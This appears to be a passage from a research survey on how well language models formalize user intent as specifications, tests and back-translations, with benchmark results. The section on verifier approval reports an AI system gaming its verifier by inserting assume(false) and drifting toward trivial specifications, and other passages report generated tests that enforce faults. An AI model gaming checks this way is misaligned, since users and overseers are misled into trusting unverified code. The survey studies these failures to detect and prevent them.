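Postconditions are harder to write for code from real projects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested five models on 420 functions from 121 open-source projects. GPT-5 wrote postconditions that accepted the correct code and rejected every faulty version for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java ones. For most of the models, fewer than half of the postconditions that accepted the correct code also rejected all the faulty versions, so a specification that raises no false alarms can easily be too weak to catch every fault.

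*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of these tests. It uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. An AI agent reads each problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, with tools to check its drafts and a budget of $2.50. The researchers then test whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, and whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Many of the hardest cases come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs that had already passed the official tests.

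Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three openly available models scored only 21.5% to 25.5%, often because their specifications didn't compile. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% if the researchers had checked only that specifications accept what they should. When asked to judge its own specifications, GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

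These results are for models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But even the best score is an upper limit on how many specifications were faithful, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input.

Benchmarks also contain errors. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications for testing whether AI can write programs together with proofs. AI had translated many of them from English, Python or another formal language, and the researchers had a language model compare the translations with their sources. They also inspected a random sample by hand and found a few that a trivial program could satisfy. In some cases the translation had lost part of the meaning, and in others the original specification, written by a person, had never fully captured its English description.

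Results are mixed even on small, self-contained problems. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) compared models with human experts on 164 such problems in Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs. The best models came close to human performance on some tasks but had trouble writing specifications strict enough to rule out wrong answers. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) found that none of 24 models correctly formalized all 40 newly prepared tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that models translating English into certain logics get the syntax right more than 90% of the time, but that no study has brought errors of meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

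The percentages are not directly comparable, because a contract in one study had to reject 55 faulty programs, while a contract in another had to withstand a competitor's hacks. But the studies all show that language models write incorrect specifications often enough that someone has to check them.

### Building the specification in pieces

One way to reduce these errors is to write the specification in steps. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) has a language model write an outline first and fill in the parts later, with a check after each step.

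The example in the Expecto paper is a puzzle about a rectangular field in which some cells contain walls. A bomb destroys every wall in its row and column, and the program must find a cell from which one bomb clears the field, or report that there is none. Expecto's outline requires that if the program answers yes, the chosen cell is valid and a bomb there destroys all the walls, and that if it answers no, no valid cell would work. At this stage "valid" and "destroys all the walls" have only English descriptions, which the model formalizes in later rounds.

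Suppose the model defines a valid cell by counting rows from 0, so that a field with n rows has rows 0 to n − 1. The user has given an example with a single-cell field and the answer row 1, column 1. With n = 1, the definition requires 1 to be less than 1. A solver can show that this is false however the model later defines "destroys all the walls", so Expecto rejects the definition before the model writes the rest of the specification, and the model tries again.

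Lee and Heo found that Expecto produced 1.20 to 2.81 times as many correct specifications for programming problems as methods that write everything in one go. On real Java bugs, it produced 3.0 to 7.0 times as many correct specifications that detected the bug. However, the check depends on the user's example. Without one, nothing in this step would have contradicted counting from 0.

### When the verifier's approval is the goal

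Code is easier to verify against a weak specification than a demanding one because there is less to prove. This becomes a problem when an AI system learns from the verifier's results.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used a language model to translate Dafny programs and their specifications into Verus. It kept the translations that the verifier accepted and showed them to the model as examples in later rounds, without retraining it. It normally also filtered out suspicious translations. In a trial on 100 programs without these filters, the model wrote `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes the verifier accept anything, in one translation. That translation became an example for the next round, and the model was soon using the statement everywhere. Even with the statement banned, the system drifted towards trivial specifications and translations that left small gaps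 in the original specifications.

In one of the filters, a language model receives only the specification and tries to satisfy it with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the verifier accepts the program, the system discards the specification. This filter could have caught the faulty specification for the common elements.

The same incentive exists when researchers do retrain a model. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a training method that gives no reward for `ensures true`, which allows every output, or for `requires false`, which declares every input invalid and so leaves nothing to prove. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes the verifier can earn more than a serious attempt that fails. The rule covers only the crudest cases and doesn't apply to a specification that leaves out one condition.

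A specification can also go wrong because its author has seen the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote when given a requirement and faulty code. The verifier usually did not approve the code. When it did, more than half of the specifications from each of the three models followed the fault in the code instead of the requirement (about 82% for GPT-5.5), and the rest were too weak. A specification copied from the program can't reveal the program's mistakes, so it is safer to have a model write the specification before it sees any code.

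### Whether formalization only moves the problem

Lahiri argues that formalization will decide whether AI makes software more reliable or just produces more of it. People increasingly accept code without reading it, and on this view specifications are the only check that can keep up with the volume. The tools for checking programs against specifications are mature, but few specifications exist for them to use. Language models can now write them. Dai and colleagues, who work on the same problem, answer that this "only relocates the trust problem", since the system that writes the specification can also be wrong.

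They are right that somebody still has to validate the specification, but that can be easier than validating the program. The repaired specification for the common elements is two lines long, and it would stay the same if the shopkeeper's program grew to several pages to handle millions of customers quickly. It would also remain useful if an AI agent rewrote the program. And as Lahiri's measure shows, people can test a specification before any program exists.

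Specifications are not always easier to get right than code, though. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification, and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python. So a model can understand a task well enough to program it and still specify it wrongly. The result doesn't show that specifications are harder in general, because the researchers selected problems on which the specification had failed. The shopkeeper also can't tell `==>` from `<==>`, so a specification is no easier for her to check just because it is short.

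The case for formalization is strongest when the specification can be partial. Lahiri suggests starting with the points on which a request is most likely to be misread and adding more where failure would be serious, rather than fully specifying every program. For the shopkeeper, a condition that no customer may appear twice on the mailing list would guard against a likely mistake, and someone could explain it to her in a sentence. Full formalization suits narrow fields with careful source documents, like 3DGen's network formats. Lahiri and his critics agree that validation is still the main obstacle for most other software.

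### What no proof can cover

Even a faithful specification and a correct proof leave something out. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith explained why in the 1985 paper *Limits of Correctness in Computers*. In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

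Smith argued that every program works with a model of the world, a simplified description that leaves out nearly everything. The specification uses the same model, so a proof that the program fits the specification can't show that the model fits the world. A proof has to start from a formal description, and the world is not one. Even a perfect proof about the warning system's software would not have added the moon to the system's model.

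The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about a program as an abstract object, whereas a running program is a physical process in a machine that can overheat or have a faulty chip. We can learn only from experience how such a machine will behave. Researchers in the field replied angrily that they had never claimed otherwise.

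Fetzer's point is correct but matters less for the shopkeeper, because her computer will nearly always follow its instructions. Smith's point affects her directly because her program models each customer as a number. Suppose a regular customer forgot her password in November and opened a second account. If the customer used both accounts in both months, she will get two letters, even though the verifier has proved that no number appears twice. If she used the old account in November and the new one in December, she will get none. An AI system that formalizes the request can't detect this from the two lists, and adding conditions on customer numbers won't help, because the lists don't record which numbers belong to the same person.

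## Generating tests and asking the user about them

The shopkeeper can't tell `==>` from `<==>`, but she can judge a test without knowing Python. The test shows only who ordered in each month and who should get a letter, so knowing the shop is enough.

Each test covers only one input, though, and the shopkeeper won't review hundreds of them. The system has to pick the few that would reveal a misunderstanding.

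### Choosing between programs by their outputs

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which finds such cases by comparing programs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a later version, which works as follows:

1. The user asks for a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs and a batch of tests.
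3. The system runs every test on every program.
4. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the output shown is right. The user answers yes, no or undefined. The last means that the function isn't meant for this input, as when someone asks for the square root of −4.
5. After a yes, the system discards the programs that give a different output. After a no, it discards those that give this output. After "undefined" it discards nothing.
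6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 a fixed number of times, then returns the remaining programs and the approved tests.

A distinguishing input is one on which two candidate programs give different outputs. To measure how evenly a test splits the programs, TiCoder divides the size of the smaller group by that of the larger one. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if every program gives the same result.

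Lahiri illustrates the dialogue with a request for the shared elements of two lists, which is also what the shopkeeper wants. The model writes two tests:

`common([1,2,3], [2,3,4]) == [2,3]`

`common([1,2,2], [2,2,3]) == [2,2]`

The user says yes to the first and no to the second, because each shared number should appear once.

Suppose the model has written ten programs. Five return each shared number once, three keep the repeats, and two merge the lists by mistake. Eight programs pass the first test and two fail, a score of 2/8. Three pass the second and seven fail, a score of 3/7, so TiCoder would ask about the second test first. When the user answers no, TiCoder discards the three programs that keep repeats. When she answers yes to the first test, it discards the two that merge the lists, leaving the five she wants.

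A no is weaker than a yes because it rules out only one output. A program that returned an empty list for the second test would not be discarded. In another variant of TiCoder, the user types the correct output, [2], and the system discards every program that returns anything else. A yes can discard correct programs, such as one that returns [3,2] for the first test when the order doesn't matter.

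The ranking sometimes picks a question whose answer rules out no programs. In one task, the intended function divides by the length of a list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed a test with an empty list, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes when it scores a test, so this test ranked first with a score of 8/11. But the intended function also crashes on an empty list, so the answer was "undefined" and no program was discarded.

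### A study with fifteen programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on fifteen programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three small Python tasks, and in each task had to find the one correct program among five. In one condition they saw all five programs. In another they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and in the third they first supplied the output for two inputs. The system removed the programs that contradicted their answers before showing them the rest.

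| Condition | Correct evaluation | Reported mental workload (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 40% | 45 | 328 s |
| Judge two tests | 84% | 28 | 284 s |
| Supply two outputs | 64% | 30 | 254 s |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both drops in workload are statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not.

One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the test with input [1,2,4,6] and output 0 correctly approved it. When the researchers hid the output and asked for it, half the participants answered 3. They might also have approved a test with 3 as the output, but the researchers didn't try this. People did reject some wrong outputs, such as one classifying "Hello_world" as only lowercase letters and an underscore. In this method, one wrong answer removes every correct program from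 the list.

The researchers had picked tests that would catch one or two of the five programs, and a model may not write such tests in ordinary use. The participants also judged the tests against a task description they were given, not against something they wanted themselves. All of them could read Python, so they could inspect the remaining programs, whereas the shopkeeper would have only the tests.

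### How many questions it takes

A sequence of k yes/no answers can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways. Telling N readings of a request apart takes a different sequence for each, so 2ᵏ must be at least N. If the readings are equally likely, the average number of questions is at least log₂ N, which is 3 for eight readings and about 6.6 for a hundred. Reaching that limit requires questions that split the remaining readings in half. Asking about a hundred readings one at a time would take about 50 questions on average, which is why TiCoder favors an even split.

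In practice, most of the improvement comes from the first question. In a trial on 427 short Python tasks, GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct for 67.1% of tasks with no questions, 81.6% after one and 83.7% after five. This suggests that the candidate programs for a small task usually follow only a few readings of the request. However, the trial replaced the user with a program that looked up each answer in the correct solution, so every answer was right. A real user who answers each question correctly 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time.

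Questions with more options need fewer rounds. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, present Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about behaviour. If a table has several rows for the same user, for example, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record? They rate a question by the share of programs it is sure to eliminate:

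DP = 1 − (size of the largest group) / (number of programs)

Here each group contains the programs that fit one of the options. A perfect yes/no question has a DP of ½ and a perfect question with four options has a DP of ¾, so narrowing down a hundred readings would take at least 3.3 rounds with four-option questions, compared with 6.6 with yes/no questions. Socrates deducts points for complicated wording, because even a question that splits the programs perfectly is useless if nobody understands it. Users answered its questions 38% more accurately than they labelled examples. The tool covers a few narrow fields, such as editing tables and photos, where it can deduce when two programs will differ.

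### Chosen inputs and random ones

A programmer can also test on random inputs, without comparing candidates. If a program is wrong on a share p of all inputs, k independent random tests all miss the fault with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. A program that fails on one input in a hundred therefore has about a 37% chance of passing a hundred tests. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 tests.

Random inputs can expose a misreading much less often than that. The two readings of "remove duplicates" give different results only if a number occurs twice. If each test is a list of five customer numbers drawn at random from 10,000, only about one list in a thousand contains a repeat, and a hundred such tests would miss the difference 90% of the time. The chosen list [1,2,3,2,4] reveals it in one test. The shop's real orders contain many repeats, so a fault that random tests almost never expose could affect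 the shopkeeper every day.

The number of tests matters most when a person has to judge each output, because they may lose patience after five, while a computer can run a million.

### Mistakes that all the candidates share

A system can find a distinguishing input only if the candidates differ. ClarifyGPT (2024) samples several programs for a request and asks the user a question in words when their outputs disagree. This depends on ambiguous requests leading the model to write programs that behave differently.

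Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption by having three models write ten programs for each task. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes text with different kinds of number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, whereas the task's tests counted only whole numbers. Since the programs agreed with each other, a tool that looks for disagreement between programs would not have asked the user which was meant.

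On the original benchmarks, the models settled on a single wrong behaviour for 3% to 32% of tasks. The highest rates were on competition problems, which may have been too hard for the models. The rate was 23% to 55% on a set of simple Python tasks whose descriptions had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, where misreading is a more likely cause.

Asking questions produced more correct programs but made the remaining mistakes harder to see. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini on ambiguous descriptions, one round of questions raised the share of correct programs from 36% to 47%, but it also raised the share of tasks on which all the programs agreed on a wrong behaviour from 23% to 37%. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the system asks about empty lists, and the answer makes the programs agree without correcting the main error.

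Sampling more programs is expensive. About 300 programs must all agree before we can be 95% confident that the model would give a different reading less than 1% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for random tests. Richter and Papadakis estimate that sampling this many would raise the cost for 378 simple tasks from $13 to $391. Even 300 samples could not reveal a reading that the model never produces.

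A system can instead create the disagreement on purpose. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), a model lists the points that a request leaves open and writes two throwaway programs for each point, one per answer. The system keeps a test input only if the two programs give different results on it. The user picks the result she wants, and the system saves her choice as a test for later versions of the program.

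Mitsui tried this on 40 tasks with one known ambiguity each. Both models produced an input that separated the two readings for 92.5% of the tasks. One model saved a test that captured the intended choice for 85% of the tasks, and the other did so for 90%. When three models were told only to write test suites for the same tasks, 42.7% of the 600 suites contained no test that separated the readings. Mitsui did not compare the method directly with TiCoder. The method also can't test a point that the model fails to list in the first step.

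Comparing outputs does not catch every failure. If every candidate program treats each customer number as a separate person, comparing their outputs won't reveal that one customer has two accounts. Two programs may also return the same list while one erases the customer file. And candidates may differ only on an input that nobody tried.

### Asking about the request in words

Other systems ask questions in ordinary language. The assistant in *Curiosity by Design* (2025) classifies requests as clear or unclear and asks questions only about the unclear ones. Deciding what to ask is harder, because a model can list many unresolved details that don't matter to the user.

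*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) filters clarifying questions by running code. A model proposes questions with two plausible answers each and writes three programs for each answer. The system runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps a question only if, on at least one input, most of the programs for one answer return one output and most of those for the other return another. Requiring a majority for each answer keeps a bug in one program from being mistaken for an ambiguity in the request.

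They tested CONTRA on programming problems for which other researchers had listed the questions that needed asking. Averaged over four models, 45% of CONTRA's questions were on the list, but it asked only 38% of the listed questions. ClarifyGPT did worse on both measures, at 17% and 28%. When models decided for themselves what to ask, 42% of their questions were on the list, but they asked only 19% of the listed questions.

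Users' answers can make a large difference on bigger jobs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real commissions on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An AI agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client, and then writes the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote software that passed every test on 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% with questions. Part of the gain from asking questions probably comes from learning technical details that the tests depend on, such as how to start the program, rather than from understanding the client better.

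A model can explain a requirement correctly and still write software that fails the corresponding test. Li and colleagues also questioned each model separately about 512 individual requirements, and this happened for 6% to 8% of them, depending on the model.

### Where the expected output comes from

In TiCoder, the user decides whether an output is right. Coding agents often write and run their own tests without asking anyone, so a misreading can affect both the program and the tests. Suppose the shopkeeper wants only the customers who ordered once, but the model thinks she wants each customer listed once. It writes `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` and a test that requires [1,2,3,4] for the input [1,2,3,2,4], when the correct output is [1,3,4]. The shopkeeper then gets a report that all tests passed.

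*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats this as a case of correlated errors, mistakes that a program and its check share. A second agent can write the tests instead, but it may pick up the same misreading if it sees the first agent's code or notes. Even if it sees neither, two agents that run on the same model may tend to misread a request in the same way.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model was worse at recognizing correct expected outputs when the code it saw was faulty, because it tended to follow what the code did. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests after seeing faulty code, and only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

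Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests that models wrote after producing faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests they wrote independently detected about 25%. Writing the tests first is therefore worthwhile, but it leaves most faults undetected. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models' tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour.

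Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed such tests over time. They inserted faults into 145 past changes to three large Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced the fault. A programmer who corrected the fault would have seen the test fail and might have undone the correction.

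The procedure made this outcome likely because the model had only the faulty code to work from and revised each test until it passed. But many test generators work this way, and their tests can show that a program has changed but not that it was correct originally.

### Tests that reject correct programs

People can also write tests that follow a particular program too closely. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source projects, was for a time the standard measure of AI coding ability. Three experts had reviewed each task. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that a second audit of 138 tasks found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

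In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't include. One task describes a single missing result in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other problems the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

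OpenAI had selected tasks that one of its models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some of them have tests that are too weak rather than too strict, and let incomplete solutions pass.

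### Stating a rule instead of an output

A test is less likely to depend on one programmer's solution if it states a rule instead of an exact output. In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs, runs the program on each and checks whether the output obeys the rule.

Suppose the shopkeeper wants her customers sorted by how much they have spent. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) lists three rules for sorting. The output must be in order, it must contain the same items as the input, and the program must leave the original list unchanged. The second rule rejects a program that returns an empty list, which the first would allow. The third rejects a program that rearranges the shop's only customer file. If Ana and Ben have both spent €90, either may come first, so an ordinary test that expects Ana before Ben would reject some correct programs.

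Random inputs are more useful here because nobody has to judge each output. A program that breaks a rule on 1% of inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing a thousand random tests. Finding faults that need a rare input, such as a repeated customer number, still requires hand-chosen inputs or a generator that often produces such cases.

A rule is also a small specification, so it can be too weak or too strong. The shopkeeper can judge the rule in English ("the same customers as before, with the biggest spenders first"), but the tool needs it in code, and she can't tell whether the code means the same thing.

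## Translating the result back into plain language

A model can also translate code back into English. Suppose the shopkeeper asked for "the same customers as before, with the biggest spenders first", and a model that reads only the code describes it as "the customers sorted by spending, from smallest to largest". She can spot the mistake without knowing any Python. People have long used this method, called back-translation, to check texts in languages they can't read.

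It works only if errors survive the return trip, and research on machine translation found early on that they often don't.

### Errors that disappear on the way back

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, put the phrase "tit for tat" through Babelfish, a free online translator. The Portuguese version was "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless because Babelfish had taken "tit" for the bird and left "tat" in English. Babelfish then translated this back into English as "tit for tat".

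A good translation can also produce a bad back-translation. Babelfish turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian that Somers considered quite acceptable, but translated it back into English as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page."

Translating the result back into plain language can hide an error by correcting it, or add a new one. When the result is a program, an added error causes a false alarm and wastes somebody's time. A hidden error is worse, because the user accepts a faulty program and has a reason to trust it.

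Somers also tested whether round trips are informative on average. Five online systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each, then translated the results back. Somers scored both directions with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference text. The correlation between the forward and round-trip scores was practically zero (−0.04). With a second measure it was 0.61, which Somers still thought far too low to be useful. Round trips often scored better than the forward translations, especially when the forward translation was poor. A system that couldn't analyse a sentence translated it word by word, and doing the same in reverse recovered most of the original words. Both scores rise with matching words even when the sentence makes no sense, so Somers wanted to repeat the experiment with human ratings.

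For six versions of current leading open models, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that round-trip scores and users' ratings gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.94. In a separate test with idioms and other difficult phrases, stronger models often kept an awkward translation awkward on the way back, because they were instructed to translate faithfully. The researchers saw this in examples they read but did not measure how often it happens. Ranking models this way is also easier than verifying a single translation, because the errors that back-translation repairs and those it adds can average out over hundreds of texts.

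Code should be easier to translate back into plain language than Portuguese is, because a programming language defines exactly what each line does. Amster and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues (2022) with noticing that Codex, an early coding model, translated formal mathematics into English far more reliably than the reverse.

Even a correct description won't reveal a misreading unless it is more exact than the request. A model could describe `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` as "removes duplicates from the list", which is true and matches the shopkeeper's request almost word for word. But that description would also be true of the other program, which drops every number that occurs twice.

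### Describing a specification without seeing the request

Clover, a system Sun and colleagues published in 2024, applied back-translation to Dafny specifications. A model wrote a description of a program from its specification alone, and GPT-4 decided whether this matched the original. According to Amster and colleagues, the check accepted all 60 correct specifications they tried. With one attempt per item, it rejected only 40% to 70% of the faulty items, depending on the type of fault.

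Amster and colleagues' own tool, claimcheck, develops the same idea. One of their examples goes as follows:

1. The request is to remove the front element of an array, which is a list of fixed length, and return the rest. The specification contains the line `ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`, where `a` is the original array and `c` is the result.
2. One model, the describer, receives the specification but not the request, and writes down in English what the specification guarantees. Here it gave the range of positions that `c` copies from `a`, "from index 0 to a.Length − 1", and explained that this means every element but the last.
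3. A second model, the judge, receives the request and the description but not the specification. It decides whether they express the same guarantee and names any difference. Here it objected that the request was to remove the first element, while the description removes the last.

For the array [5,7,9], the request calls for [7,9], but the specification requires [5,7]. The specification is therefore both too weak, because it accepts a wrong output, and too strong, because it rejects the correct one. A verifier wouldn't detect the mismatch, because a program that drops the last element satisfies the specification.

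If the describer had only put the symbols into words, without its added explanation, it would have misled the judge. Dafny counts positions from 0 and stops just before the second number in the brackets, so the line leaves out the last element. But the last element is at position a.Length − 1, so "from index 0 to a.Length − 1" sounds like the whole array.

The describer must not see the request, because a model that has just read "remove the front element" may report that a line of the specification does this when the line only looks roughly right. When Amster and colleagues showed the describer the request, the share of faulty specifications that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while the share of faithful ones it accepted stayed the same or rose. Withholding the request is more reliable than telling the describer to ignore it, because a model may not follow that instruction.

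However, the specification begins with the method's name, `remove_front`, which nearly reveals the original request to the describer. The describer got this example right, but replacing such names with neutral ones would make the check stricter.

### How much the back-translation adds

A simpler approach would be to show one model the request and the specification and ask whether they agree. To compare the two approaches, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 requests paired with formal texts, of which 362 are Dafny specifications and 2,872 are theorem statements in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, three languages for computer-checked proofs.

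Most of the faulty pairs came from damaging a correct formal text, for instance by negating it or changing a number. A judge could score well on such pairs just by noticing that a text looked edited. Amster and colleagues therefore also edited correct texts in ways that kept their meaning, such as adding a double negation or the words "and true". Of the 1,854 faithful pairs, 1,029 contain these harmless edits. For Dafny and Lean, a computer proved that each edited text was equivalent to the original. For the other two languages, the researchers used only edits that preserve meaning under the rules of logic.

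The evaluation compared claimcheck with two versions of the simpler approach. In the plain version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received both texts and answered yes or no. In the informed version, it also received the list of harmless edits and common mismatches that claimcheck's judge uses. Claimcheck also used Sonnet 4.6 as its judge, with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the describer. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs rejected, so a judge that always answers yes scores 50.

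| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, plain | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single model, informed | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points above the plain version and 4.2 to 6.0 above the informed one. The list of harmless edits accounts for part of the first gap, so the second is a fairer measure of the back-translation. Amster and colleagues also checked that the list wasn't simply an answer key. When they removed some of the edits used in the benchmark from it, the scores changed by at most 0.8 points.

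Surprisingly, claimcheck did worse when its judge could see the specification as well as the description of it. This judge rejected more of the faithful pairs. When the researchers removed the description, the judge's score fell by another 2.8 to 6.0 points, to below that of the informed single model.

Most of claimcheck's gain came from raising fewer false alarms. It caught slightly more faulty specifications than the informed single model in Dafny (94.5% against 92.3%), but slightly fewer in Isabelle and Rocq, and clearly fewer in Lean (88.4% against 95.9%). It still scored higher in Lean because it accepted more of the faithful specifications, about 87% against about 70%, judging from the averages. People soon ignore a check that rejects three in ten faithful specifications. But for someone who mainly wants to avoid missing faults, the single model is the better choice in Lean.

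The benefit also depends on the judge. Amster and colleagues tried three other models as judges, using the version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the specification. For GPT-5.6 Luna, claimcheck improved on the plain single model by 18.6 to 25.2 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored 91.4 to 94.8 without help. With claimcheck it stayed within a point of its own informed score in every language, sometimes above and sometimes below. Hiding the specification from Gemini might have helped, as it did with Sonnet, but they didn't test that. The informed version with Gemini still scored higher in all four languages than claimcheck did with Sonnet. If a better judge is available, using it helps more than adding a back-translation.

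An earlier comparison found that back-translation worked worse than judging translations directly. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested ways to judge Lean translations of problems from China's university entrance exam. Direct judging scored 0.85 and back-translation 0.65 on F1, which combines the share of accepted translations that are correct with the share of correct translations that are accepted.

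Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Amster and colleagues point out that Yu and colleagues used only one older model, DeepSeek-V3, and hand-labelled translations. Those translations contained mistakes made by a model, which may be harder to detect than a negated theorem. Plain negations, which Amster and colleagues consider the easiest faults to catch, make up 92% of the faulty statements in their Isabelle set and 83% in their Rocq set.

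Back-translation could easily hide one of the mistakes that Yu and colleagues describe. The exam problem defines Sₙ as the sum of the first n terms of a sequence that starts at a₁, but the Lean version added up a₀ to aₙ₋₁. Those are also n terms, so a describer could fairly call them "the first n terms". The judge would then compare two matching phrases that refer to different sums.

### What an acceptance is worth

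The share of faults that a check catches doesn't directly answer the shopkeeper's question, which is how likely a specification is to be wrong once the check has accepted it. That also depends on how many were wrong to begin with. Let f be the share of faulty specifications, c the share of faithful ones that the check accepts, and d the share of faulty ones that it rejects. Then:

- the share of accepted specifications that are faulty is f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)c];
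- the share of alarms that are false is (1 − f)(1 − c) / [(1 − f)(1 − c) + fd].

On the Dafny pairs, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications and rejected 94.5% of the faulty ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 specifications and 10% are faulty. claimcheck would accept about 825 of the 900 faithful ones and 5 or 6 of the 100 faulty ones, so about 0.7% of the accepted specifications would be faulty, down from 10%. It would reject about 169 specifications, of which about 75, or 44%, would be faithful.

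If half the specifications were faulty, about 5.7% of the accepted ones would be wrong and only 8% of the alarms would be false. This case is plausible, since Claude Opus 4.6's specifications failed at least one test on nearly half of the competition problems in Verus-SpecGym. The same check can therefore seem to flag too much when the model writes good specifications and let many errors through when it writes bad ones.

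If 100 of 1,000 Lean statements were faulty, claimcheck would miss about 12 of the faults and raise roughly 110 false alarms. The informed single model would miss about 4 and raise roughly 270. To catch the 8 extra faults, somebody would have to review about 160 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile for a medical device, but hardly for a mailing list.

These figures assume that real faults are as easy to notice as the ones in the benchmark. The 0.7% is probably optimistic, because a larger share of the accepted specifications would be faulty if real faults were subtler.

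### When training hides the errors

An organization that relies on back-translation might want to train a model on its own documents. Oksanen (2026) tested this in *INVAR-Agri* on operator manuals for farm machinery, which the manufacturer publishes in up to 26 languages. If a model translated each version back into English, an expert who reads only English could check them all.

Oksanen used rules and a language model to plant 5,332 errors in translations into 24 languages. Some changed a number or a unit, and others replaced a word with its opposite, weakened "must" to "should", or removed a "not" or a condition. EuroLLM, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, then translated the faulty texts back into English. Oksanen counted an error as detected if a careful reader could have noticed it in the English. Oksanen tested EuroLLM before and after training it on other manuals from the same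 manufacturer.

After the training, the back-translations did better on the usual measures. They matched the official English text more closely, and an automatic quality score rose from 80.0 to 84.9. But the share of planted errors that remained visible fell from 87% to 67%, excluding removed conditions, which Oksanen couldn't measure reliably. For weakened obligations, the share fell from 94% to 30%.

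One English manual contains the sentence "Used oil must be collected and disposed of." Oksanen's Estonian version had "should" instead of "must". The trained model translated the Estonian back into English as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." An English reader checking only this back-translation would have approved the Estonian text, although it had turned a requirement into a recommendation.

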